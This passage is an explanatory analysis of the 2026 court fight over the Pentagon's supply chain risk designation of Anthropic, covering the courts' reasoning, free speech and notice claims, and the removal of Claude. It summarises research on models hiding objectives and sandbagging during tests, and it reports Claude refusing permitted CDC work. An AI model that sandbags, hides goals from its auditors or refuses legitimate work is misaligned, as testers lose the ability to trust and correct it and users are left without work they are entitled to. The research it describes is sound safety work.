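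At the 30 July hearing in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, argued that this change of reasons was strong evidence of pretext, according to Parloff's live notes (2026). Judge Lin also counted it as a sign of pretext. The main danger described in the memorandum had been remote interference, which the Department could probably have ruled out by asking the contractors that run its systems.

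But Michael had already raised the second danger in the memorandum, before the lawsuit. He wrote that Anthropic could "surreptitiously alter" Claude in advance of an operation, a phrase that Anthropic quoted in its April brief. He also mentioned the risk of unapproved changes by the vendor. These were secondary points until the claim about remote access failed.

James Harlow, for the government, explained the remaining fear by contrasting Claude with a rifle. He said a buyer can take a rifle apart to check that it meets specification, but the Department cannot do this with a frontier model. He added that the Department must keep acquiring the latest models, and each new version gives the developer another chance to add a guardrail without telling anyone. Judge Lin asked whether drones were any different, since a shipment might contain software that made them self-destruct. Harlow answered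 that AI models are far larger and more opaque than even traditional software.

An engineer can read a drone's source code to see what the drone is programmed to do, but reading a model's weights reveals little. As Mongan pointed out, this is true of every frontier lab's models. A better contract would not remove the fear of tampering. In a court filing, the government said that Anthropic could secretly alter a model in advance "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". If that is the danger, a lab that has agreed to "any lawful use" poses it too.

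The government had no sign that Anthropic had poisoned anything. In his declaration of 24 March, Michael mentioned an audit of the Department's existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, but the government never claimed that the audit had found any. Future versions were a more reasonable worry, but the Department decides whether and when to install them.

### Whether testing would find a hidden fault

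Anthropic relied on the Department's tests as protection against a hidden fault, and Judge Lin noted that the government offered no evidence that the tests were inadequate. Research published before the dispute suggests that the government could have made a better case.

Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, deliberately trained a model to have a goal that it would not reveal. Developers often train models using a second, automatic system that scores their answers. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, taught their model a list of 52 supposed biases in such scoring systems and trained it to exploit some of them. The model then tried to get high scores even when this made its answers worse for the user, including by exploiting biases that it had not been trained to exploit.

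Four teams that did not know the goal then had three days to find it. Three could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it failed.

Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and the fourth may have lacked skill or luck as well as access. But the tests described in the court record also consist of sending prompts and comparing the replies, so the Department's position was closer to the fourth team's. Unlike the Department, all four teams had the advantage of knowing that there was something to find.

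Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, CAISI's counterpart, studied "sandbagging", a more specific kind of concealment in which a model performs below its real ability during a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black, Bowen and colleagues (2025) had one group prepare five models, some of which underperformed only under certain conditions. A second group could not reliably identify which ones were sandbagging, either by questioning the models or by examining their internal activity. A little extra training, even on a single correct example, brought the sandbagging models up to full performance. But it sometimes improved the others as well, so a tester who relied on this method would wrongly flag some of them.

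The British result applies to the Pentagon's problem only by analogy. A sandbagging model deliberately underperforms in tests, whereas the Department feared a model that would pass its tests and fail in the field. Such a model may be even harder to catch, because a good result gives testers no reason to look further.

Together, the studies support Michael's first premise. Even a capable buyer that tests a model only with prompts could miss something a developer had hidden. The studies provide no evidence that Anthropic or any other lab is likely to hide anything from a customer. They also suggest that, instead of excluding a lab, the Department could ask every lab to let cleared auditors examine its weights and training records. Such audits take time, and Hegseth's policy of putting new models to use within 30 days of their release leaves little of it.

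### The refused prompts at the CDC

The government's clearest example of Claude failing a federal user was the CDC's trouble with refused prompts in 2025. Harlow argued at the July hearing that a guardrail had stopped the CDC from using Claude for a permitted purpose. The Department feared the same thing would happen when the lives of soldiers or civilians were at stake.

During the contract talks, Anthropic told the Department that the issue was "now almost resolved" and pointed out that the CDC was using the commercial model. Judge Lin made the same point to Harlow, who replied that the incident still showed what a guardrail could do.

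Both sides have a point, because they were talking about different risks. The incident is evidence that Claude's training can interfere with legitimate government work. Such a clash is easy to imagine at a health agency, whose scientists have good reasons to ask about dangerous germs that a public chatbot ought to be careful with. But the incident is not evidence of sabotage. Users could also see that Claude had refused, and the company could do something about it. Tests with realistic prompts are a good way to find this sort of problem before a model goes into use, if the testers try the right tasks.

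Claude may have refused tasks for the Pentagon as well as the CDC. According to Courthouse News, the Pentagon said that it had, and the D.C. Circuit majority counted more than one such refusal, whereas Judge Lin discussed only the CDC. How much a Pentagon refusal should count depends on which version of Claude was involved. A refusal by Claude Gov would mean that Anthropic's special training for national security work had fallen short, while one by the commercial version would add little to the CDC's experience.

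### The question about the Venezuela operation

The other incident began with a conversation between an Anthropic executive and a contractor. Michael wrote that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active military operations, and that this "raised material doubts" about whether the company would disable its software. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) summarises the D.C. Circuit's account of the episode. According to news reports that Anthropic put into the record, the company had raised concerns with Palantir, which supplies data software to the military, about the role of Anthropic's technology in the operation of 3 January 2026 to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode reflected a misunderstanding.

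At the July hearing, Harlow said that a senior Anthropic official had asked whether it was right to use the company's technology in an ongoing operation. He added that the contractor was concerned that anyone had asked at all. In his view, a company that passes moral judgment on one operation may build that judgment into its next model. He would not give more detail about the question because it concerned active operations.

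Judge Lin asked whether the official might only have wondered if Claude was a good choice for the task. Harlow replied that the record ruled this out, but Lin's August ruling did not accept Harlow's argument. Mongan said Anthropic had assured Hegseth in person that it did not want to interfere in operations.

The difference between the two readings matters because an engineer who doubts that a model can handle a task helps the Department by saying so, while an executive who disapproves of the operation itself gives officials some reason to wonder what the company will do next time. But even on the government's reading, asking a question is much less serious than disabling a product.

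Michael's own words also weaken the point. He wrote that the existing contract "clearly permitted" the use in question, which would mean Anthropic had no limit to enforce. The D.C. Circuit majority nevertheless saw a dispute over what the contract allowed. The Department could have been certain of its rights and still doubted that Anthropic agreed. But if the news reports identified the right operation, it took place two months before the memorandum, and Michael negotiated with the company for most of the time in between.

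Harlow also mentioned a worry that Anthropic might not be protecting classified details. The Department already has a procedure for this, since it can review and withdraw a company's facility clearance.

### From open objection to secret sabotage

The government relied on Anthropic's attitude to connect these incidents to sabotage. Harlow argued, correctly in principle, that a company's speech can be evidence of its intentions. If a supplier's chief executive announced that he would never let his software help win a war, the Department could reasonably take him at his word. Amodei, however, had opposed two kinds of use, publicly supported most of the company's military work and offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

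Mongan argued that a saboteur would never have behaved like Anthropic, because someone planning to poison a model would promise the Department anything it wanted and keep quiet. This argument is persuasive for a company that intended sabotage from the start, but less so for one that turned bitter after losing its largest military customer, or for a single angry employee with access to the training process. However, such an employee could work at any lab. Hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI had signed a letter against the same Pentagon demands, and the Department went on to expand its business with both companies.

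Officials also did not act as if they expected sabotage, given the Defense Production Act threat, Michael's email of 4 March and the later talks over Mythos.

Michael gave a more plausible version of his concern in his *All-In* interview. He did not want the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin to design weapons with a model that had a "policy bias based on their constitution, their culture, their people", Semafor reports. Amodei has said that training on the constitution gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". Such a model might conceivably give slightly worse help with work that conflicts with those values, even if nobody at Anthropic intended it.

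The Department could have tested for this by giving several labs' models the same design problems and comparing the results. Judge Lin found very little in the administrative record to explain the basis for any of Michael's concerns. Every lab also makes choices about how its model should behave, so changing supplier does not remove the worry. Anthropic has perhaps made itself an easier target by publishing its principles and describing them in human terms.

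### How the two courts weighed the risk

Judge Lin concluded that once the government dropped its claim about remote access, only "trust" distinguished Anthropic from other suppliers, and that distrust alone could not make the company a potential saboteur.

The opacity of AI models mattered more at the D.C. Circuit. In May, the judges pressed both sides on whether it justified the designation, according to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*, and Judge Rao seemed receptive to the argument that courts should not second-guess the Department's view of a security risk. Judge Katsas was willing to "forget about the concern about the kill switch", but said the Department still had a problem because "the model is unpredictable", Axios reports. Sharon Swingle, for the government, argued that the main issue was trust and that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines".

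Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic's lack of a kill switch did not settle the matter, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version and the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". He added that Hegseth could choose "a clean break" rather than look for a narrower solution, because finding out how each prime contractor used Claude would have meant delay, expense and uncertainty.

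The courts did not disagree about the technology, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute. The majority's own reading of the law did not require ill intent, so Anthropic's admission that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks supplied most of the evidence.

The image of amber is partly apt, but the Department never had to accept a new Claude model without testing it. Katsas's point would justify exclusion more clearly if the Department could not tell what a model would refuse to do until after installing it. Openly trained refusals are the easiest kind of change to find by testing with prompts. A secret fault is much harder to find, but the government had no evidence that Anthropic would plant one.

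Swingle's prediction of new red lines is also hard to support from the history of the contract, because Anthropic had been giving up limits rather than adding them. The bitter dispute might have made the company less accommodating, and it could add refusals through training without changing its contract. The Department was entitled to consider these possibilities, but it was guessing about what Anthropic would do.

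### One supplier or all of them

The grounds that the government relied on apply to the labs very unevenly:

| Ground | Anthropic | Other frontier labs |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot fully inspect the model | Yes | Yes |
| The developer could hide a fault in a new version | Yes | Yes |
| The developer trains the model to refuse some tasks | Yes | Yes, in OpenAI's case at least |
| The company refused an "any lawful use" clause | Yes | None publicly known |
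| An executive questioned a military operation | Yes, by the Department's account | None publicly known |
| The company criticised the Department's demands in public | Yes | Mostly employees, not the companies |

The technical grounds, which are the ones that could endanger a soldier, apply to all the labs. If they justified a designation, the Department would have had to consider designating every supplier of a frontier model or explain why testing was enough for the others. The grounds specific to Anthropic concern its bargaining and its speech. They could still matter if they made a hidden fault more likely, but the government never showed how they did.

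Under the majority's reasoning, the Department did not have to show this, because the refusals Anthropic openly trained into its models were a risk in themselves. That reasoning would also apply to OpenAI's models, even though OpenAI accepted the "any lawful use" clause, because the clause does not change trained refusals.

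## Retaliation, free speech and fair notice

Anthropic's bargaining and public criticism set it apart from the other labs, and the Constitution treats the two differently. The government may refuse to buy from a company that rejects its terms, but it may not punish a company for its opinions. Before it officially labels a company a danger, it normally has to give notice and consider a reply. Anthropic argued in both courts that the government had punished it for its opinions and denied it this process. Judge Lin agreed in August 2026, but the D.C. Circuit disagreed in September.

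### The test for retaliation

Officials can violate the First Amendment without banning any speech. They retaliate if they use some other power, such as the power to cancel a contract, to punish someone for speaking. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied a test with three elements, all of which Anthropic had to show:

1. It engaged in speech or other activity that the First Amendment protects.
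2. The government's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from continuing.
3. The protected activity was a "substantial motivating factor" in the government's decision.

The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same thing without the speech. Judge Lin stressed that proving it could have done so is not enough. Suppose a county cancels a road-builder's contract the day after the owner attacks the county's leaders in a newspaper, and the builder had also missed three deadlines. The missed deadlines would have justified the cancellation, but the county must prove that officials would have cancelled because of them even if the owner had said nothing.

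The government did not contest the second element before Judge Lin. On the first, it argued that a dispute over contract terms involved no protected speech. Judge Lin rejected this argument, relying on two Supreme Court decisions. In *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), the Court treated a union's pay talks with a state as a matter of great public concern. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), about a New York official accused of pressing insurers to drop the NRA, the Court refused to treat measures against business relationships as unrelated to speech.

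The D.C. Circuit majority also found the first two elements satisfied, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), which reproduces the majority's reasoning. The courts therefore disagreed only about causation.

Causation matters because refusing a contract term is not necessarily speech. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) calls Anthropic's refusal principled, even noble, but argues that "the refusal itself is not speech". If the refusal alone caused the designation, the retaliation claim fails, however unfair the designation was.

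Dorf on Law allows for one exception. The Supreme Court held in *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023) that a state could not force a designer to create custom websites expressing a message she opposed. A language model is built partly from expression, including Claude's constitution, so Anthropic could perhaps have argued that the Department was demanding custom expression from it. Anthropic did not make this argument, which would have fitted better if Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act to order the company to retrain Claude. With the "any lawful use" clause, the Department was asking only for permission.

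### The looser test for contractors

The government has more freedom to respond to speech when it acts as an employer. *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968) involved a teacher whose school board dismissed him over a letter to a newspaper. Under that ruling, courts weigh the employee's interest in speaking against the employer's interest in running an effective service. In 1996 the Supreme Court extended this balancing test to independent contractors, in a case brought by a rubbish haulier who had criticised his county's commissioners. A contractor can therefore lose its contract over public criticism if the criticism does enough harm to the work.

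Judge Lin held that the looser *Pickering* test did not apply, because the government had not acted as a customer. A customer can end a contract or choose another supplier, but the government also shut Anthropic out of every federal agency and told private companies to stop dealing with it. The government's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that the test does not cover actions beyond keeping or ending a contract.

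That concession most weakens the case for the ban Hegseth announced on 27 February. The formal Section 3252 designation looks more like a customer's decision, since it excluded Anthropic only from certain military systems. Judge Lin did not separate the two, and the government had agreed that she should consider the measures as a whole.

Judge Lin also applied the looser test, in case it was the right one, and Anthropic still won. She thought the measures went far beyond what the government needed to guard against a hypothetical risk of tampering. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not say whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment. She took this as a warning of what could follow if a lack of trust were enough to justify punishing critics.

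### What Trump and Hegseth posted

President Trump posted his order on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before Hegseth's 5 p.m. deadline, although Amodei had refused the day before. Trump wrote that the "Leftwing nut jobs" at Anthropic had made a "DISASTROUS MISTAKE trying to STRONG-ARM the Department of War" and make it obey "their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". He said the government would not do business with the company again. He threatened to use the "Full Power of the Presidency", with "major civil and criminal consequences", if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out.

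Hegseth's post on X complained about both the contract and Anthropic's attitude. He wrote that the Department must have "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose". He accused the company of "corporate virtue-signaling" and of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has influenced many people in AI safety. He called Anthropic's stance "fundamentally incompatible with American principles", promised the military "a better and more patriotic service", and ended the post with "This decision is final."

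### Judge Lin's account of the cause

Judge Lin relied on the wording of the posts, the timing of the measures and the Michael memorandum.

She read "strong-arm", which appears in both posts, as an accusation that Anthropic had used public pressure. She saw little else the word could refer to, because the private negotiations had been respectful and the company had offered to help the Department change supplier. Her reading is possible, but Trump's next words were about terms of service. An official might well feel strong-armed when a supplier the military depends on refuses to change its terms, even if the supplier never speaks to a journalist. Hegseth's remarks about rhetoric and ideology are better evidence for her conclusion.

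The timing is also ambiguous, because the measures came one day after Amodei's public statement but on the day of the deadline. Judge Lin found it more telling that Hegseth announced the punishment on social media before the Department had begun the formal process. She thought this made sense only as a way to make a public example of Anthropic.

The memorandum is the strongest of the three because it is the government's own explanation of the risk. Michael wrote that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat with DoW" and cited its leaders' public statements and its conduct in the press as reasons for distrust. Judge Lin called such passages direct evidence of motive.

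The government answered that it would have assessed the same risk even if Anthropic had refused the contract term without any public comment. Judge Lin rejected this defence for several reasons. The Department had accepted the usage limits for two years. The record contained no mention of a supply chain risk until the dispute had become public. The government had cited one of Michael's negotiating emails because it referred to trust, but in that email he was asking Anthropic to trust the Department.

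The government also argued that a department intent on punishing speech would not have kept negotiating after Anthropic went public. Judge Lin thought Michael was trying to reach a deal by email while Hegseth was responding to the press coverage by publicly punishing the company. She found it plausible that the Department would have quietly signed a contract after making an example of Anthropic.

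### The D.C. Circuit's account of the cause

Judge Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, started much earlier. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet in 2024 and 2025 the Department did nothing to punish it, and instead gave it a $200 million agreement and tried to expand the relationship. The Department kept negotiating after Amodei published his long essay in January 2026, and acted only when the talks broke down. On this account, the company's advocacy had stayed much the same, while its final refusal of the "all lawful uses" term was new.

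Katsas gave Hegseth's insults little weight. He wrote that such rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether executive action is lawful. He also thought that the post, "for all its flourishes", was about the contract, and that the First Amendment allowed the Department to stop dealing with a supplier it considered a security risk. Judge Henderson did not address the First Amendment question because she would have decided the case on the statute alone.

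### Where the two accounts differ

| Point of difference | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Actions under review | The President's order, Hegseth's ban and the Section 3252 designation | The exclusion under Section 4713 |
| Speech in question | Mainly Anthropic's public criticism of the Department's demands in early 2026 | Mainly its advocacy of AI safety since its founding |
| Main evidence | The posts, the memorandum and the government's later arguments | The order of events from 2024 to March 2026 |
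| Burden of proof | Anthropic had to show that speech was a substantial factor, and the government that it would have acted anyway | Anthropic had to show that its speech caused the exclusion |
| Deference | Some on national security, none on the meaning of the First Amendment | More on national security, and little weight for officials' rhetoric |

How much the timeline proves depends on which speech is considered. The Department's patience in 2024 and 2025 is good evidence that it tolerated general arguments for AI safety, but weaker evidence that it would tolerate a supplier criticising the Department itself during a negotiation. The January essay falls somewhere between the two, because it discussed military AI but did not directly attack the Pentagon.

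The burden of proof matters if officials had both motives, which seems likely. Under Judge Lin's approach, the government would lose in that case unless it showed that the contract dispute alone was enough. Under the test as the majority stated it, uncertainty about the cause would count against Anthropic. In the reasoning that Reason reproduces, the majority also does not address the memorandum's complaints about the press, which are the evidence hardest to explain as a mere contract dispute.

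If Anthropic had refused the term in a private letter on 26 February and said nothing in public, Hegseth would probably still have designated the company, because he had threatened two days earlier to do so if it did not agree. Judge Lin's best answer is that newspapers were already covering the dispute when Hegseth made the threat, so the threat may have been a reaction to publicity.

If Anthropic had criticised the Department just as loudly but signed the contract before the deadline, it would have escaped designation under the terms of Hegseth's ultimatum. Judge Lin disagreed, because the government told her in the summer that Anthropic could poison a model whatever the contract said. But the government's lawyers made that argument months after the designation, to defend it. Hegseth's ultimatum is better evidence of what he would have done in February.

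The refusal is therefore probably enough to explain why the Department stopped buying from Anthropic. It is a poor explanation for ordering the housing finance agency and the Treasury to drop Claude, since neither was using it to fight a war. It is also a poor explanation for forbidding contractors any commercial activity with the company, a ban that the government admitted to Judge Lin no statute authorised. The harsher a measure was, and the less it helped the Department as a customer, the more likely officials meant it as punishment.

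That distinction explains much of the conflict between the two rulings, but not all of it. Hegseth made both formal designations on the same day, largely for the reasons in Michael's memorandum. The designations differ too little in scope to explain why Judge Lin called one retaliation and the D.C. Circuit found that the other was not.

### The case for the government

Supporters of the government can point out that almost every supplier gives reasons for refusing a term. If publishing those reasons made the refusal protected speech, any company could gain legal protection in a contract dispute by issuing a press release. The defence that officials would have acted anyway is meant to prevent this, but it requires them to prove what they would have done if the company had said nothing publicly.

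Harlow's argument that a company's speech can be evidence of its intentions also has a precedent. The Supreme Court held in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993) that the First Amendment lets courts consider a person's words as evidence of motive. But Michael's complaint that Anthropic used the negotiation for "public relations" has little to do with sabotage.

The government's most useful precedent in the western states is *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026). In that case, the Ninth Circuit held that hostile remarks in talking points issued alongside an executive order did not prove retaliation, because the President would have signed the order anyway on national security grounds. Judge Lin distinguished the case because the hostile language about Anthropic was in the orders themselves. Her distinction works well for the two posts. It works less well for the Section 3252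 designation, because the main reasons for it were about security, although the memorandum also included complaints about the press.

In the D.C. Circuit, 15 outside briefs supported Anthropic and one supported the government. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed the brief for the government. His concern is a supplier's power over military missions. Support for Anthropic extended beyond the administration's usual opponents. *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks*, a commentary from the conservative think tank AEI, found that Judge Lin's March opinion significantly strengthened the company's claim by treating AI safety as an important public debate.

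### The right to notice

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking away a person's liberty or property without due process of law, and companies count as persons for this purpose. Damage to a company's reputation does not trigger this protection by itself. Under what courts call the "stigma-plus" test, it can if the government also took away something to which the company had a legal right.

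The leading example is *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971). A police chief put up notices in a town's liquor shops forbidding them to sell to a named woman. The notices embarrassed her and removed her right to buy alcohol like anyone else, so the chief should have given her a hearing first. A contractor's equivalent right is to be considered for government work on the same terms as others, even if it is not entitled to any particular contract.

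The D.C. Circuit applied this test to the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies on 18 August 2026, in the case of the lidar maker Hesai. Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, held for a three-judge panel that listing the company harmed its reputation and barred it from certain contracts. The Department therefore had to tell Hesai what it planned, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond before the decision became final.

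The government may postpone these steps only if it shows a specific need to hurry. For example, an owner who learns that officials are about to seize his yacht can sail it away. The Department argued that companies with advance notice might hide their links to foreign governments, but it could not explain how notice would have helped Hesai do that, especially since Hesai was already on the list. Garcia also rejected the argument that the error was harmless, because the court could not assume that a reply would have made no difference when the Department had never allowed one.

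Judge Lin relied heavily on this ruling nine days later. Officials had called Anthropic a threat to American lives and barred it from federal work, so she found both harm to its reputation and the loss of a legal right. The government replied that the company's revenue had grown in the spring. She gave this little weight because her injunction was protecting Anthropic at the time.

Judge Lin also found no need for haste. The Department controlled when it would install any future Claude model, so it had time to ask Anthropic about the risk. Secrecy could not explain the lack of notice either, because the government later filed the entire administrative record in public. Most importantly, she thought notice could have changed the decision. The main danger in Michael's memorandum was that Anthropic could reach a deployed model, and Anthropic would have told the Department that it could not.

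### Why late notice was enough for the D.C. Circuit

Section 4713 lets an agency head delay notice if "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action, but the supplier must still get notice and a chance to respond as soon as practicable afterwards. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that the Department's need was urgent. It rejected the due process claim because the Department had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given the company a fair chance to object.

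The Department refused Anthropic's request for reconsideration on 3 June, two weeks after the court heard the case, according to MLex's *US DoD rejects reconsideration of Anthropic supply chain risk determination* (2026). The government still asked the judges to rule on the merits instead of dismissing the petition as premature. Anthropic agreed that the judges could do so, but complained that the government should have told it about the refusal sooner, as Miller (2026) reports in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*.

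The ruling is in tension with *Hesai*. Within six weeks, the same court held that a Chinese company should have had notice before the Pentagon listed it and that an American company could be given notice after its exclusion. Two differences might justify this. Congress expressly allowed delay in Section 4713, and the Department was using Claude while American forces were fighting. But a statute cannot excuse a breach of the Constitution, so Section 4713 helps justify the delay only if the urgency was real.

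The evidence of urgency is mixed. The Department had known about the usage limits for two years and planned to keep using Claude for up to six more months, so it had little reason not to give Anthropic a week to reply. But officials could reasonably have wanted to stop contractors at once from building Claude into more systems, since each new use would be harder to remove later.

The reconsideration is a better answer to *Hesai*, because the Department eventually read Anthropic's reply and reached the same decision. By then it knew that the company had no remote access to Claude, and it kept the designation because of the risk in future models. That suggests earlier notice might have changed nothing. But Hegseth had publicly called his decision final in February, and his department had been defending it in court since March. Companies have a right to be heard beforehand partly because officials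 find it much harder to change their minds once they have announced a decision and defended it.

### The refusal of a stay in April

The D.C. Circuit's unsigned April order, in which Judge Henderson joined her two colleagues, foreshadowed parts of the September decision. The order did not decide the merits, but it described Anthropic's refusal of the contract term as the "impetus" for the exclusion.

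Anthropic said it was suffering constitutional harm as well as losing money. The judges thought its interests were "primarily financial". The company had not shown that it was speaking any less during the lawsuit, and in their view it wanted a hearing mainly to keep valuable contracts. They also noted signs that the dispute had helped its business, including Amodei's remark to staff that Claude had reached second place in the app store. They still counted some of its losses as irreparable, because Anthropic could not recover the money even if it won.

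Besides the military's need to choose its own suppliers in wartime, the judges mentioned that relations had broken down so far that Amodei had "publicly" called the Department's statements "straight up lies". Those words came from the internal memo leaked to the press. A court can fairly treat a loss of trust as a practical problem, but if angry words about an agency show that trust is lost, the agency can use almost any harsh criticism as evidence for cutting off the critic.

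### The appeals still open

On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned the three judges or the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider. A full court normally rehears a case only if it is exceptionally important or if the panel's decision conflicts with other rulings, and Anthropic argued both. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that the majority's reading of Section 4713 gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicted with Judge Lin's. It warned that other companies could now face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

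Leon Panetta, who led the CIA and the Defense Department under President Obama, backed the request, as did other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that they argued the company's position strengthens America's lead in AI and is consistent with Catholic teaching.

The Pentagon declined to comment, and Bot Mutiny had seen no response from the government by 14 October. The lack of a response at that stage means little, because under the federal appeal rules the other side is not allowed to answer a petition for rehearing unless the court asks it to. Courts ordinarily ask for an answer before they grant a petition.

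The Ninth Circuit appeal matters less now because it concerns only Judge Lin's preliminary injunction, which her final judgment replaced in August. The government would have to appeal that judgment for the Ninth Circuit to review her findings on retaliation and notice. The government never asked for an emergency stay of the injunction, but it had little need for one because the injunction did not require the Department to use Claude and the Section 4713 designation remained in force throughout.

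Morse predicts that the full D.C. Circuit will rehear the case, based on a count of past reversals. That count leaves out the pro-executive rulings that the full court let stand, and the court rehears very few cases in a typical year. The conflict with *Hesai* is a more specific reason to expect a rehearing. Two of the three judges who decided that case, Garcia and Cornelia Pillard, are active members of the court and can vote on the petition. Democratic presidents appointed most of the active judges. Trump appointed both judges in the Anthropic majority, but Henderson, who dissented, is also a Republican appointee.

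Even if the full court rehears the case, it may not rule on Anthropic's free speech claim. Judges usually avoid constitutional questions when a statute settles the case, so the court could adopt Henderson's reading of Section 4713 and leave the disagreement over retaliation unresolved. The designation would stay in force during the rehearing unless the court suspended it.

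## What the designation changed in practice

The measures against Anthropic took effect long before any court ruled on them. Federal agencies began cutting off Claude within hours, and contractors started looking for other models. Many of them were acting on online posts by President Trump and Secretary Hegseth that went much further than either supply chain statute allows.

### The orders as announced and as the law allows

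Read literally, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic would have stopped a firm that supplies food to an army base from using Claude to answer its customers' emails.

| Measure | Whom it covered | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The President's order, 27 February | Every federal agency | Judge Lin barred most of the agencies in the suit from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban, 27 February | Any business between Anthropic and any military contractor | Set aside, with no statute to support it |
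| Section 3252 designation, 3 March | Suppliers and subcontractors for the Department's national security systems | Set aside |
| Section 4713 designation, 3 March | The Department's information technology contracts, and subcontracts for its work | In force |

Hegseth's ban could not have worked as he wrote it. The Department got Claude through its contractors' platforms, and he wanted it to keep using the model for up to six months. Contractors that obeyed him "effective immediately" would have had to end the Department's access. Amazon and Google, which both work for the military, also supply Anthropic with computing power.

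The government conceded in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that no statute authorised the ban. It asked Judge Lin to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he said. She refused, because the Department has wide freedom to choose its contractors and could enforce the ban by quietly denying new work to companies that ignored it. Hegseth had still not withdrawn the ban when she ruled in August. At the preliminary injunction hearing, the government's lawyer had said that he would not agree to an order blocking the ban and that the Department would "take action as needed". Several law firms had suggested to clients that military contractors might want to reconsider their relationship with Anthropic.

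Judge Lin's ruling does not settle whether a President could order every agency to drop a product if he had a better reason and followed a fair procedure. Anthropic argued that the President had no authority to give such an order, but she rejected this claim because the company had not done enough to prove it. She instead blocked the agencies from carrying out his order because it was retaliatory and came without notice.

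### How the civilian agencies complied

The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employment, blocked access to Claude on the day of the President's post. State Department staff received instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP and strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor). The next day the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to authorise a Claude model. The Department of Homeland Security prepared firewall blocks, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, paused projects that used Anthropic's AI and sent the company stop-work orders.

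The President had allowed six months for "Agencies like the Department of War who are using Anthropic's products". A civilian agency could have read this as covering it too, but few seem to have done so. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March it asked employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". An agency would ordinarily do that before deciding to remove software.

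Judge Lin found that eight civilian agencies had issued final orders to stop using Anthropic's products: the Treasury, State, Homeland Security, Energy, GSA, the Office of Personnel Management, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Housing Finance Agency. Five others, including NASA and the Commerce Department, had taken steps that she did not consider final. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, had suspended Claude only "until further guidance". Some of the agencies that Anthropic sued had taken no relevant action.

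The injunction of 26 March restored the legal position as it stood before the President's post. Agencies could use Claude again but did not have to, and they could still move to another supplier for a lawful reason. By the summer the government was arguing that Anthropic had suffered little because its federal contracts had not been terminated. Judge Lin attributed the contracts' survival to her injunction. However, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says in its summary of the D.C. Circuit case that the Department of War cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation. The government may have been counting contracts that remained formally open, or ones the injunction had revived.

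An injunction could not restore all the business Anthropic had lost. One of its partners, which had been paying it millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. A company that has rebuilt its product around another model has little reason to switch back when a court allows it.

### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

On 5 March the Department's Chief Information Officer gave its components 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from "all DoW systems and networks". They also had to write the restriction into every current and future contract with the defence industry.

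The injunction against the Section 3252 designation did not stop the removal, because the broader Section 4713 designation remained in force and the Department may choose its own software with or without a designation.

The military used Claude in the war with Iran after the President's order, according to a CBS News report cited in *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026). The word "despite" in that title is a little misleading, since the order gave the Department six months to phase Claude out. On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Department's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products then in use in Iran operations, according to *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026).

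In early June the Department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, as Vincent reported. Michael did not say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks.

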